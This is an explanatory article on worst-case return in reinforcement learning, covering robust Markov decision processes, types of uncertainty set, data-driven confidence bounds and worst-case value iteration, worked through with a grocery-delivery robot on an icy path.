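# Worst-case return as a safety metric for reinforcement learning policies, and how it is computed

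## What worst-case return measures

Worst-case return measures how badly a policy could perform if the world is less favourable than its designers' best guess. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent learns what to do from numerical rewards. A policy's worst-case return is its average performance in the environment where it does worst, out of all the environments that might be the real one. The idea comes from statistics and decision theory. Researchers report worst-case return beside average performance because a policy can do well on average and still do very badly in some environments.

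### A robot on an icy path

Suppose a robot delivers groceries across a park. It can take a short path that may be icy or a longer road that never is. "Always take the path" and "always take the road" are both policies. A delivery by road earns a reward of 6. A delivery by the path is quicker and earns 10, but if the robot slips, it breaks and the reward is −90.

The return is the total reward collected in one run, here one delivery. In longer runs, designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps after the start by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Return varies from run to run, and on the path it is either 10 or −90. Expected return is the average over this randomness. If the robot slips on 2 per cent of trips, the path's expected return is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−90) = 8, which is higher than the road's.

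The usual mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (at the shop, delivered, broken), actions (path, road), rewards, and transition probabilities, which are the fixed chances of each next state given the present state and action. The 2 per cent is a transition probability. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the expected return as

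R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, P is the full list of transition probabilities, and rₜ is the reward at step t. With the rewards and starting point fixed, P is the environment.

But the 2 per cent is only an estimate. Say last winter's records fit any slip rate from 1 to 6 per cent. The best-estimate environment, at 2 per cent, is the nominal model, and the whole collection of environments considered possible is the uncertainty set, written 𝒫. The worst-case return of π is then

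min R(π, P), taken over all P in 𝒫.

At a slip rate of p, the path has an expected return of 10 − 100p, which falls to its lowest value, 4, at 6 per cent. The road's expected return is 6 at every slip rate. The path therefore has a higher expected return than the road in the nominal model, 8 against 6, but a lower worst-case return, 4 against 6.

If the real slip rate lies in the set, the path will average at least 4 over many deliveries, though any single delivery can still end at −90. A set built from random data may miss the real rate. Grand-Clément includes an exercise on such sets, and its reasoning applies to any fixed policy. If the method of building the set captures the true environment with probability 95 per cent, the lower bound on the average holds with at least that probability.

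People often picture the minimum as the choice of an adversary, sometimes called Nature, who sees the policy and then picks the worst environment in the set. In the basic definition, the adversary picks once, before the run begins, and cannot change the probabilities during the run. Because the adversary sees the policy first, different policies can have different worst environments, and a single policy can have more than one. Grand-Clément shows that at least one exists whenever the set is compact, which for a finite MDP means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. If the slip rate could be anything below 6 per cent but not 6 per cent itself, there would be no worst environment, and the expected return could approach 4 but never reach it.

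### Two meanings of "worst case"

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines a worst-case criterion for each of two kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty means that the designers don't know the true probabilities, such as how often a robot slips. Inherent uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when they know those probabilities exactly, since the robot may still slip on any given run. The survey calls both criteria the "Worst-Case or Minimax Criterion" and uses the phrase "worst-case return" for both, but the formulas differ. Under parameter uncertainty, the worst-case return is the lowest expected return across the possible models. Under inherent uncertainty, there is only one model, and the worst-case return is the lowest return of any single trajectory the policy can produce in it.

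The literature uses "worst-case" for both the lowest expected return over a set of environments and the lowest return that can occur in a single run of one environment, so readers have to check what the minimum ranges over. It helps to call the first the "worst-case return" and the second the "worst outcome". For the path, the worst-case return is 4 and the worst outcome is −90.

The worst outcome is −90 whether the robot slips on 6 per cent of trips or on one in a million. Coraluppi and Marcus make this explicit in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, where a trajectory's probability matters only in whether it is zero. Worst-case return does depend on the probabilities, but only through the expected return in each environment. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses the now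 more common terms "epistemic" for uncertainty from lack of knowledge and "aleatoric" for uncertainty from chance, and describes an objective that takes the expected value in each MDP as neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty.

Neither number can replace the other. If the nominal model contains no ice, the path's worst outcome in that model is 10, but its worst-case return over slip rates from 0 to 6 per cent is still 4. More data can raise the worst-case return by narrowing the range of slip rates, but it doesn't change the chance of a slip on a path that really is icy. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction between epistemic dangers, which an agent can avoid once it has learned enough, and the risk that some actions will backfire however well the agent knows its world.

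The two quantities coincide when the set of environments is wide enough. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, study sets that contain every environment within a distance δ of the nominal model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. They prove that once δ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal model, the problem becomes one about the worst path through that model. Making an event of probability p certain takes a divergence of exactly log(1/p), so a set this wide includes environments where any bad event that was merely possible is now certain. For the robot, p is 0.02 and log(1/p) is about 3.9. A set of that width includes an environment where every trip along the path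 ends in a fall, and the worst-case return drops from 4 to −90. At that point the worst-case return no longer measures uncertainty about the slip rate and shows only that slipping is possible.

### Why the average is not enough

García and Fernández reproduce a small example from Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994). The example has two policies, π and μ, and one environment with three states and known probabilities.

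| | Policy π | Policy μ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 311 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |
| Worst outcome | 44 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

The term 2γ appears in all four entries, so discounting cannot affect the comparison. Policy π has an expected return 1 higher than μ's, but its worst outcome is 266 lower. For μ the worst outcome equals the average, so every run must return the same amount, while some runs of π return only 44.

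Someone who saw only the top row would choose π without knowing how low its return can fall, so a safety judgement needs a second number. Heger, who framed the problem as minimising costs rather than maximising rewards, warned that the expected value "can be treacherous" as a basis for decisions. But the bottom row alone would still rank μ above π if π averaged 3,000, and it doesn't show how often π returns 44. Critics consider worst-case criteria too pessimistic for these reasons.

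Coraluppi and Marcus look for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those whose worst-case cost stays under a stated limit. In Heger's example, put in terms of reward, requiring every run to return at least 300 rules out π and leaves μ. If the required minimum is only 40, both policies meet it, and the rule selects π because its average return is higher.

Heger's reversal comes from chance within a known environment, while the robot's reversal, from 8 against 6 to 4 against 6, comes from uncertainty about which environment is the real one. The average return doesn't show either risk, and a report that gives only one kind of worst case omits the other risk.

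### Measuring a policy and choosing one

Worst-case return began as part of a decision rule. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered a statistician who must choose a decision procedure knowing only that the true probability distribution belongs to some class. For example, an inspector must accept or reject a factory lot after testing a sample, without knowing what share of the lot is defective. A procedure's risk under each possible distribution is its expected loss plus the expected cost of the observations. The minimax solution is the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. Wald thought it reasonable when prior probabilities over the distributions don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. With rewards in place of losses, the rule becomes maximin, which selects the option whose worst case is best. Because Wald's risk is already an expectation, its maximum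 corresponds to worst-case return and not to the worst single outcome.

Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, illustrates the rule with three options and five scenarios, one of which will come about.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Option 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

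Decision theorists call the lowest payoff in an option's row its security level. Maximin compares the security levels and picks option 1. An option's security level depends only on its own row, so option 3 has a security level of 3 whatever the other options offer. Worst-case return is the security level of a policy, where the scenarios are environments and the payoffs are expected returns.

Robust MDPs extend this to problems with many steps. A robust MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities or rewards are known only to lie in an uncertainty set. Grand-Clément traces the model to Satia and Lave (1973) and dates the field's active period from the mid-2000s. Recent papers such as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still cite Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) for the formulation. Most of this research is about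 solving the maximin problem, which means finding the policy with the highest worst-case return. Computing a given policy's worst-case return is the inner minimization in that problem, and researchers call it the policy evaluation problem.

Sometimes it is enough to evaluate existing policies. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) cites earlier work that compared the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer. Because the guidelines already existed, the analysts only had to evaluate each one against the set of plausible disease models.

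An example in Grand-Clément's notes shows how much searching over policies can raise the worst-case return. From a starting state, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, and the agent then returns to the start. There are two possible environments, which differ only in which action is the good one. With γ = 0.9, a policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0, because that action is always wrong in one of the environments. A policy that tosses a coin every time gets about 2.37 in either environment. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first choice, and from then on takes whichever action has proved good, gets about 4.29. Each figure is correct for its own policy, so the 0 is not the highest return that a policy can guarantee in this problem.

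### Which way the errors run

In realistic problems, nobody can try every environment in the set, so most reported worst-case returns are approximations. Whether they are too high or too low depends on the method.

If a tester tries only some of the environments and reports the lowest expected return found, that figure cannot be below the true minimum, because the true minimum is taken over all the environments, including those tried. Suppose the tester tries the path at slip rates of 1, 2 and 4 per cent and finds expected returns of 9, 8 and 6. The tester reports 6, but the true worst case is 4. Lecture notes from Stanford CS221, a course on artificial intelligence, state the same fact for games, where a player does at least as well as the minimax value against any opponent other than the one who minimises the player's score. A better search brings the reported figure closer to the true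 minimum. If the figure stays too high, the policy looks safer than it is.

Enlarging the set can instead make the computed worst-case return too low. If an analyst allows slip rates up to 10 per cent for convenience, the minimum falls to 0, because the adversary keeps every old option and gains new ones. Analysts do this deliberately when the larger set is easier to compute with. A standard method, which Grand-Clément and colleagues examine, replaces a set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In a rectangular set, the adversary can choose independently for each state. A proved lower bound is also at or below the true value, by definition.

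The tests show that the path's worst-case return is at most 6, and the bound from the enlarged set shows that it is at least 0. The path therefore fails if the operator requires at least 7 and passes if the operator requires at least −5. The path also meets a requirement of 3, but neither calculation can establish this because 3 lies between the two bounds. In general, a search can show only that a policy fails a requirement, while a lower bound can show only that it meets one.

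These inequalities apply to true expected returns, but a tester usually has only averages from a limited number of runs. In the worst environment, where the slip rate is 6 per cent, there is about a one in 22 chance that 50 deliveries will pass without a fall, and the tester will then record an average return of 10. Four falls in 50 would give an average of 2, which is lower than the true worst case. A tested average therefore needs a margin for sampling error before anyone treats it as an upper limit on the worst-case return.

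## Deciding which environments count

A worst-case return can be interpreted only if the reader knows which uncertainty set it was computed over. On the icy path, the same policy had a worst-case return of 4, 0 or −90, depending on the highest slip rate the set allowed. Anyone who reports a worst-case return therefore has to say which environments the set contains and why.

Most sets of environments contain the nominal model and a range of models that differ from it. The measure of difference determines what the adversary can do, in particular whether it can create transitions that the nominal model rules out.

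### Changing the transition probabilities

For a given state and action, let p(s′) be the nominal probability of moving to state s′, and let q(s′) be the probability the adversary picks in its place. The q(s′) can't be negative and must add up to 1.

The simplest set gives each probability its own interval:

ℓ(s′) ≤ q(s′) ≤ u(s′) for every s′.

An MDP with such intervals is called an interval MDP. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes it as the usual model in work on learning from data. The adversary can raise or lower each probability within its interval as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. If an interval runs from zero to some positive number, the adversary can add or remove that transition. Many methods avoid this by assuming that the analyst already knows which next states are possible.

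A ball limits the total departure from the nominal model. The total variation ball of radius δ is

½ Σ |q(s′) − p(s′)| ≤ δ.

Total variation distance is half the L1 distance, so a total variation radius of 0.04 is the same as an L1 radius of 0.08. With a total variation radius of δ, the adversary can move up to δ of probability from good next states to the worst one, even if that state originally had zero probability.

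The contamination set looks similar but works differently:

q = (1 − δ)p + δh, where h is any distribution.

With probability 1 − δ the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability δ an adversary chooses it. The minimum expected value of the next state is then (1 − δ) times its average value under the nominal model plus δ times the value of the worst state in the model (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*).

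A Wasserstein ball accounts for the distance between states. In its simplest form, the adversary can move probability between states as long as the amount moved times the distance it travels, summed over all moves, is at most δ. This allows new transitions, but the farther away a state is, the less probability the adversary can move to it.

The Kullback–Leibler ball is

Σ q(s′) log( q(s′)/p(s′) ) ≤ δ.

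If p(s′) is zero and q(s′) is not, the sum is infinite, so the adversary can make rare transitions common but cannot add one that has zero probability under the nominal model. This holds at any radius, even one large enough to make a slip certain.

Suppose there is a pond beside the icy path, and a robot that falls in earns −490. The nominal model includes the pond as a state but gives it a probability of zero. The Wasserstein set uses a distance of 1 between a slip and a safe delivery, and a distance of 10 between the pond and either of them. The path's worst-case return is then as follows.

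| Set | Size | Without the pond | With the pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | ±0.04 on each probability | 4 | −12 |
| Total variation | 0.04 | 4 | −12 |
| Contamination | 0.04 | 4.08 | −11.92 |
| Wasserstein | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.027 | about 4 | about 4 |

At these sizes, the five sets are almost equivalent when there is no pond. With the pond, total variation lets the adversary send 4 per cent of trips into the water. The Wasserstein adversary can send at most 0.4 per cent there, which would lower the return by 2 points, and it lowers the return more by using its allowance to cause slips instead. The Kullback–Leibler adversary can't send any trips into the water.

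The right figure depends on why the nominal model gives the pond zero probability. If a fence makes the pond unreachable, then −12 describes an accident that can't happen. If nobody has fallen in yet but somebody could, the Kullback–Leibler figure leaves out the worst danger on the route. And if the designers forgot to include the pond as a state, none of the five sets will account for it.

Balls can also include shifts in implausible directions. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, consider a trading agent that learns from historical prices, which its own trades did not affect. A large buy order tends to push the price up, but a symmetric ball that includes this upward shift must also include an equally large downward one. They replace the ball with an ellipse-like set that can extend further in the plausible direction. This makes needless pessimism less likely,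 though they acknowledge that it can still occur.

### Physical parameters and rewards

Engineers often know which physical quantity is uncertain. They may know that a loaded robot weighs between 8 and 12 kilograms and that the friction coefficient of the ground lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The set is then

𝒫 = { P_θ : θ in Θ },

where θ is a pair of values for mass and friction, Θ is the rectangle of allowed pairs, and P_θ is the environment that results. The adversary picks one pair for the whole run and can't make the robot heavy on the climb and light on the descent. Separate intervals on every transition probability would allow such impossible combinations. New transitions appear only if the physics produces them at some allowed value, as when a light robot on slick ground slides off a kerb.

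Schnitzer and colleagues study sets of this kind with a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a command gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the position, while the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere. Data from one position therefore narrow the possibilities at all the others, and the set is smaller than one that treats each position separately. But links between states make the minimum much harder to compute. The guarantee also depends on the model having the right form. If a wheel is worn, there may be no combination of mass and friction that reproduces the robot's behaviour.

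Rewards can be uncertain too, for example when designers learn them from human preferences. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, keep the transitions fixed and let the reward function r vary in a ball around a nominal one, r₀:

‖r − r₀‖₂ ≤ α.

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pairs of states and actions. This adversary can't move the agent anywhere new and can only make the places it already visits less rewarding. The most damaging choice cuts rewards most where the policy goes most often, and the worst-case return is

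(nominal expected return) − α‖d‖₂,

where d lists the discounted expected number of visits to each pair.

With γ = 0.9, these visits always add up to 10. A policy that stays at one pair forever has ‖d‖₂ = 10, and a policy that spreads its visits evenly over four pairs has ‖d‖₂ = 5. If α is 1, the first policy can lose 10 points and the second only 5, so a policy that depends on one source of reward is more exposed to a mistake about that source.

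### Building a set from data

Suppose the robot has taken the path 100 times and slipped twice. At 95 per cent confidence, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, gives a range of slip rates compatible with this record, from 0.24 to 7.04 per cent. If the true rate were at the upper limit, two or fewer slips in 100 trips would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the lower limit, two or more would be equally unlikely. The worst case is the upper limit, so the path's worst-case return is 10 − 7.04, or about 3.

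The 95 per cent guarantee for sets built from random data takes only a few lines to derive. Let P* be the true environment and let 𝒫 be the set built from the data. If P* lies in 𝒫, then R(π, P*) is one of the values over which the minimum runs, so

min R(π, P) over P in 𝒫 ≤ R(π, P*).

The bound therefore holds whenever the set contains the true environment, so a method that captures it at least 95 per cent of the time gives

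Pr( R(π, P*) ≥ computed worst case ) ≥ Pr( P* in 𝒫 ) ≥ 0.95.

The bound can hold even when the set does not contain the true environment. A true slip rate of 0.1 per cent lies outside the interval above, but the path's average return would then be 9.9, which is over the bound of 3. The argument also holds for all policies at once, so it still applies if someone used the same data to choose the policy.

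The 95 per cent refers to datasets, not deliveries. If many operators each collected 100 trips and built a set this way, at least 95 per cent of them would get a valid bound on the average return. The guarantee also assumes that the trips are independent and come from the environment the robot will face, so it would not cover a harsh winter if the trips were recorded in a mild one.

A model with many transition probabilities needs a wider interval for each. Schnitzer and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error equally among them. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 probabilities, so each interval is allowed a 0.05/400 = 0.000125 chance of excluding the true value. The chance that at least one does so is then no more than 5 per cent. At this stricter level, two slips in 100 trips are compatible with a slip rate of up to about 13.6 per cent, and the path's worst-case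 return drops from 3 to −3.6.

Pooling data can recover some of this loss. If five paths have the same slip rate and each has two slips in 100 trips, the pooled record is 10 slips in 500. The 95 per cent upper limit for that single rate is about 3.65 per cent, which gives each path a worst-case return of 6.35, higher than the road's 6. But if one path is shaded and icier than the others, the pooled limit may be too low for it.

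If the robot has never tried an action in some state, the probability interval for each next state runs from 0 to 1, and the adversary can send the robot to any state in the model. Even a large dataset may leave this uncertainty in place if the policy that collected it avoided certain actions, as Chenreddy and Delage point out in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One of their examples is deciding when to replace an ageing machine. An operator who always replaces machines early will have long records but know little about how worn machines fail.

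### Filling the gaps between observations

Counting doesn't work when states are continuous, because a robot rarely returns to exactly the same position and speed. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that nearby states behave alike. Their environments are deterministic, so taking action u in state x always leads to the same next state f(x, u) and the same reward ρ(x, u). Both functions are unknown, but each has a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast it can change:

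‖f(x, u) − f(x′, u)‖ ≤ L_f ‖x − x′‖ and |ρ(x, u) − ρ(x′, u)| ≤ L_ρ ‖x − x′‖.

The uncertainty set consists of every pair of functions that obeys these limits and reproduces all the recorded transitions. The policy is a fixed sequence of T actions from a given starting state. Finding the exact minimum is a non-convex problem, so Fonteneau and colleagues compute a lower bound on it. They string together T recorded transitions that use the right actions in the right order. The records don't quite join up, since each may start some distance from where the last one ended. The bound is the sum of the recorded rewards minus a penalty for each gap. With N steps left, the penalty is the length of the gap times

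L_ρ(1 + L_f + L_f² + … + L_f^(N−1)).

Any chain of records gives a valid bound, and the method picks the chain with the highest.

For example, suppose a robot starts at position 0, pushes, then brakes, with L_ρ = 1 and L_f = 2. The only recorded push began at 0.1, earned a reward of 5 and ended at 1.0. The only recorded braking began at 1.2 and earned 4. The gap of 0.1 between the robot's start and the recorded push lowers the bound by 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, because the error affects the first reward and can then double before it affects the second. The gap of 0.2 between the end of the push and the start of the braking lowers it by another 0.2. The robot will therefore earn at least 9 − 0.5 = 8.5.

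Fonteneau and colleagues tested the approach in a simulated world where a puddle with large negative rewards lies between the robot and its goal. They removed the records of those rewards from the data and ran two algorithms on the rest. Fitted Q iteration, a standard algorithm, treated the unrecorded area as similar to its surroundings and sent the robot through the puddle, while the algorithm that maximised the lower bound sent it around.

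The bound was rather conservative in that test, and it weakens quickly over longer runs when L_f is greater than 1. With L_f = 2, L_ρ = 1 and ten steps left, the multiplier is 1,023, so a gap of 0.01 lowers the bound by more than 10 points of reward. Denser data shrink the gaps, and the bound approaches the true return as the size of the largest unsampled region approaches zero. The bound is only guaranteed to hold if the constants are large enough. At a cliff edge, a tiny step changes the outcome abruptly, so no finite constant is large enough, and a bound that assumes one could be too high.

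### How much data estimation needs

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues bounded the number of samples a learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible, which is a harder task than evaluating one policy. The set of environments is a Kullback–Leibler ball around a nominal model that the learner knows only through samples. The learner can draw any number of next-state samples for any state and action.

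When the radius is very small, the number of samples has the same order as in ordinary reinforcement learning:

(number of states) × (number of actions) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Halving the permitted error ε requires four times as many samples. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 requires about a thousand times as many, because rewards much further in the future count and estimation errors have longer to build up.

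As the radius grows, the probability of the rarest transition, p_min, starts to matter. Once the radius exceeds p_min, the upper bound can grow by a factor of up to about 1/p_min, which is 50 for a 2 per cent slip and a million for a one-in-a-million failure. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that some problems need samples in proportion to 1/p_min over a wide range of radii. The adversary can multiply the chance of a rare disaster, so the worst case depends on exactly how rare it is, but the learner sees it only about once in every 1/p_min samples. If the true slip rate is 2 per cent, there is a 36 per cent chance of seeing no slips in 50 trips. The estimated slip rate is then zero, and no Kullback–Leibler ball around that estimate includes an environment where slips occur, however large its radius.

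At the largest radii, where only the worst possible next state matters, the sample requirement no longer depends on ε and is on the order of (number of states) × (number of actions) / p_min. The learner only has to see each possible transition, not measure how often it occurs. The upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors for very small and very large radii, but gaps remain in between.

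These results leave out constants, so an operator can't use them to calculate the number of trips. They also don't apply to other kinds of set. For a fixed policy, Xu and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε² under contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets. They define return as the long-run average reward per step and assume that, in every environment in the set, the policy can eventually get from any state to any other. The delivery robot doesn't meet this condition, because it never leaves the broken state.

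### Choosing the radius

A radius can allow for sampling error, which the analyst can calculate from a confidence level and which shrinks as data accumulate. Grand-Clément suggests adjusting the radius for each transition to the number of times that transition appears in the data. A radius can also allow for the difference between the environment that produced the data and the one where the policy will run. Wang and colleagues use a radius of this second kind, which stays the same however many samples the learner draws. An operator can estimate last winter's slip rate closely from five hundred of that winter's trips, but needs weather records or engineering judgement to estimate how much worse next winter could be.

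If the radius is too small, the set may leave out the real environment, in which case the guarantee fails. If it is too large, the worst-case return describes environments nobody expects to meet. When no single radius is well justified, it helps to report the worst-case return at several. Without the pond, the path's worst-case return under a total variation ball of radius δ is 8 − 100δ. It is 8 at radius 0, 6 at 0.02 and 4 at 0.04, so the path matches or beats the road up to a radius of 0.02, which corresponds to a slip rate of 4 per cent.

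Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, instead start from a loss that the operator is willing to accept and look for the largest uncertainty set that keeps the loss within it. If the robot's operator can accept a loss of 2 from the nominal return of 8, that set contains every slip rate up to 4 per cent. The operator still has to judge whether the slip rate on the ice could exceed 4 per cent, but this is easier to investigate than the right value of δ.

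Chen and colleagues apply the idea to disturbed observations, where the policy receives a slightly wrong state but the environment itself stays the same. A single radius, or maximum disturbance size, is a poor guide to how harmful these disturbances are, because their effect depends on the policy and on which measurement is disturbed. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a policy trained by a standard algorithm lost 399 of its 422 points of discounted return under disturbances of up to 0.20, while a policy trained to resist disturbances lost only 12 of its 349. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a constant error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity cut the average total reward from 3,548 to 415, while the same error in the torso's angle did no harm.

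Their method therefore sets a separate limit for each measurement in each state and makes the limits as wide as possible on average, subject to the accepted loss. The exact problem is intractable, so they solve an approximation. They tested the method in 48 settings with four kinds of attack. The largest loss was within the tolerance in 77 per cent of the settings and at most 1.25 times the tolerance in 85 per cent. Some losses were much larger, including one of 128 where the tolerance was 40. The four attacks may not have found the worst disturbance in each set, so the true losses could be higher, and the method does not guarantee that they stay within the tolerance.

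## Calculating the worst case in a finite model

The icy path had one uncertain number, so its worst case was easy to find. A model with 100 states may have an uncertain risk in every state. Even if each risk could take only two values, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible environments, too many to evaluate the policy in each. An analyst can still calculate the worst case exactly if the uncertainty set is rectangular, by working through the states one at a time.

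### The adversary's MDP

Suppose an operator's policy is to run a machine at full speed for as long as it works. The machine earns 1 at every step, and after each step it may break down. The chance of a breakdown is between 1 and 5 per cent, with 2 per cent as the best estimate. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. The policy leaves the operator no choices, but the adversary can choose the breakdown risk within that range.

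Grand-Clément treats this as a separate MDP in which the adversary is the agent. It has the same states, discount factor and starting point as the original. The adversary's actions in each state are the lists of transition probabilities that the uncertainty set allows there, and its reward is the negative of the policy's expected reward.

A rule that fixes the adversary's action in every state corresponds to one environment in the set. The adversary's expected return under that rule is minus the policy's expected return in that environment. The worst-case return is therefore minus the adversary's highest achievable expected return, and analysts can find it with standard methods for solving MDPs. The adversary usually has infinitely many actions, such as every risk from 1 to 5 per cent, but these methods still work if the set of actions is compact.

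The adversary acts at every step in its own MDP, so it could raise the risk at one step and lower it at the next, which the basic definition of worst-case return doesn't allow. With a rectangular set, this extra freedom doesn't let it lower the return any further, because the adversary, like any agent in a discounted MDP, can do as well as possible by always taking the same action in the same state.

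The calculation also assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. If the operator planned to run the machine fast for 100 steps and then slow it down, the state would have to include a step counter, and a two-state model would grow to about a hundred states.

### The worst-case Bellman equation

Let v(s) be the policy's worst-case return when a run starts in state s. If the policy takes one fixed action in each state and earns r(s) there, then

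v(s) = r(s) + γ min Σ q(s′)v(s′),

where the minimum is over every list of probabilities q that the set allows in state s. This is the worst-case Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has no minimum in it: the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state. Here the adversary makes that average as low as the set allows.

The unknown v appears on both sides, but Grand-Clément shows that exactly one v satisfies the equation in all states when γ is less than 1. At least one environment in the set is the worst for every starting state, so the analyst doesn't have to repeat the calculation for each starting state.

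For the machine, take γ = 0.95. The broken state is worth 0, so if v is the value of a working machine and p is the breakdown risk,

v = 1 + 0.95 × min (1 − p)v.

Since v is positive, the adversary picks the highest risk, 5 per cent. The equation becomes v = 1 + 0.9025v, so the worst-case return is 1/0.0975, or about 10.26.

### Value iteration

With more states, the worst choice in one state depends on the values of the other states, which the analyst doesn't yet know. Value iteration starts from a guess at these values and improves it in rounds.

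1. Give every state a starting value, such as 0.
2. In each state, find the probabilities q that make the average value of the next state as low as possible, using the current values.
3. Replace the state's value with r(s) plus γ times that lowest average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ) in a round. Every value is then within ε of the true one.

For the working machine, the values run 1, 1.90, 2.72 and so on, reaching 6.58 after ten rounds and 10.20 after fifty.

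The largest error in any state shrinks by at least the factor γ each round:

(largest error after t rounds) ≤ γᵗ × (largest error at the start).

To see why, suppose each current value is within e of the true one. Any weighted average of the current values is then within e of the same average of the true values, so the lowest averages also differ by at most e. The update multiplies the lowest average by γ, which leaves an error of at most γe.

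With γ = 0.95, the machine can't earn more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so a starting guess of 0 is off by at most 20. The bound then guarantees an error below 0.01 after 149 rounds. With γ = 0.99, the limit on earnings is 100 and the guarantee takes 917 rounds. The stopping test often ends the calculation sooner. For the machine at γ = 0.95, it ends the calculation after 76 rounds, because the chance of a breakdown shrinks the error further.

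If rewards are never negative and every value starts at 0, the values rise towards the true ones without exceeding them. An analyst who stops early therefore still has a valid lower bound on the worst-case return.

The calculation also identifies a bad environment, the one with the minimising probabilities from the last round. The policy's return in this environment may be further from the worst case than the calculated values are. Grand-Clément shows that if those values are within ε of the true worst-case values, the return is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the worst case, which is 0.38 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95. Evaluating the policy directly in this environment gives an upper bound on the worst-case return.

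The error bound requires discounting. If return means the long-run average reward per step, there is no γ to shrink the error, and Xu and colleagues note that the usual argument fails for any measure of the error's size. They recover a version of the argument by tracking only the differences between states' values, but their conditions rule out models with a permanent breakdown, such as this one.

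### Finding the worst probabilities in one state

Step 2 is an optimisation problem of its own, the inner minimisation, and its difficulty depends on the type of set.

Intervals are the easiest case. Suppose a state has three possible successors.

| Value of successor | Nominal probability | Interval | Worst probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
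| 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

The analyst first gives every successor its lower limit. These add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to hand out. The successor worth 0 comes first and takes 0.15, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.2. The remaining 0.10 goes to the next lowest, the successor worth 6. The average value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2,

against 8.2 at the nominal probabilities.

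No other choice of probabilities gives a lower average. If one successor's probability were below its upper limit while a higher-valued successor's was above its lower limit, the adversary could reduce the average by moving some probability from the higher-valued successor to the lower-valued one. The procedure stops only when no such move is left. At that point, at most one probability is strictly between its limits, here the 0.2 on the successor worth 6.

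Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, describe an equivalent method for intervals of equal width around the nominal probabilities. It starts from the nominal probabilities and shifts as much probability as the limits allow from the highest-value successors to the lowest-value ones. Most of the computation goes into sorting the successors by value, which takes on the order of n log n operations for n successors. The analyst has to sort again each round because the ranking can change as the values change.

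With a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of probability from the successor worth 10 to the one worth 0, and the average is again 7.2. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write this kind of minimum as the nominal average minus a penalty. For a total variation ball, the penalty is the radius times the gap between the highest and lowest state values. If the three successors are the only states, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

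The formula leaves out the rule that probabilities can't be negative. At a radius of 0.8 it gives 8.2 − 8 = 0.2, which would require a probability of −0.1 for the best successor; the true minimum is 0.6. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification can let in absurd models. However, it can only underestimate the worst-case return, because leaving out the rule amounts to minimizing over a larger set.

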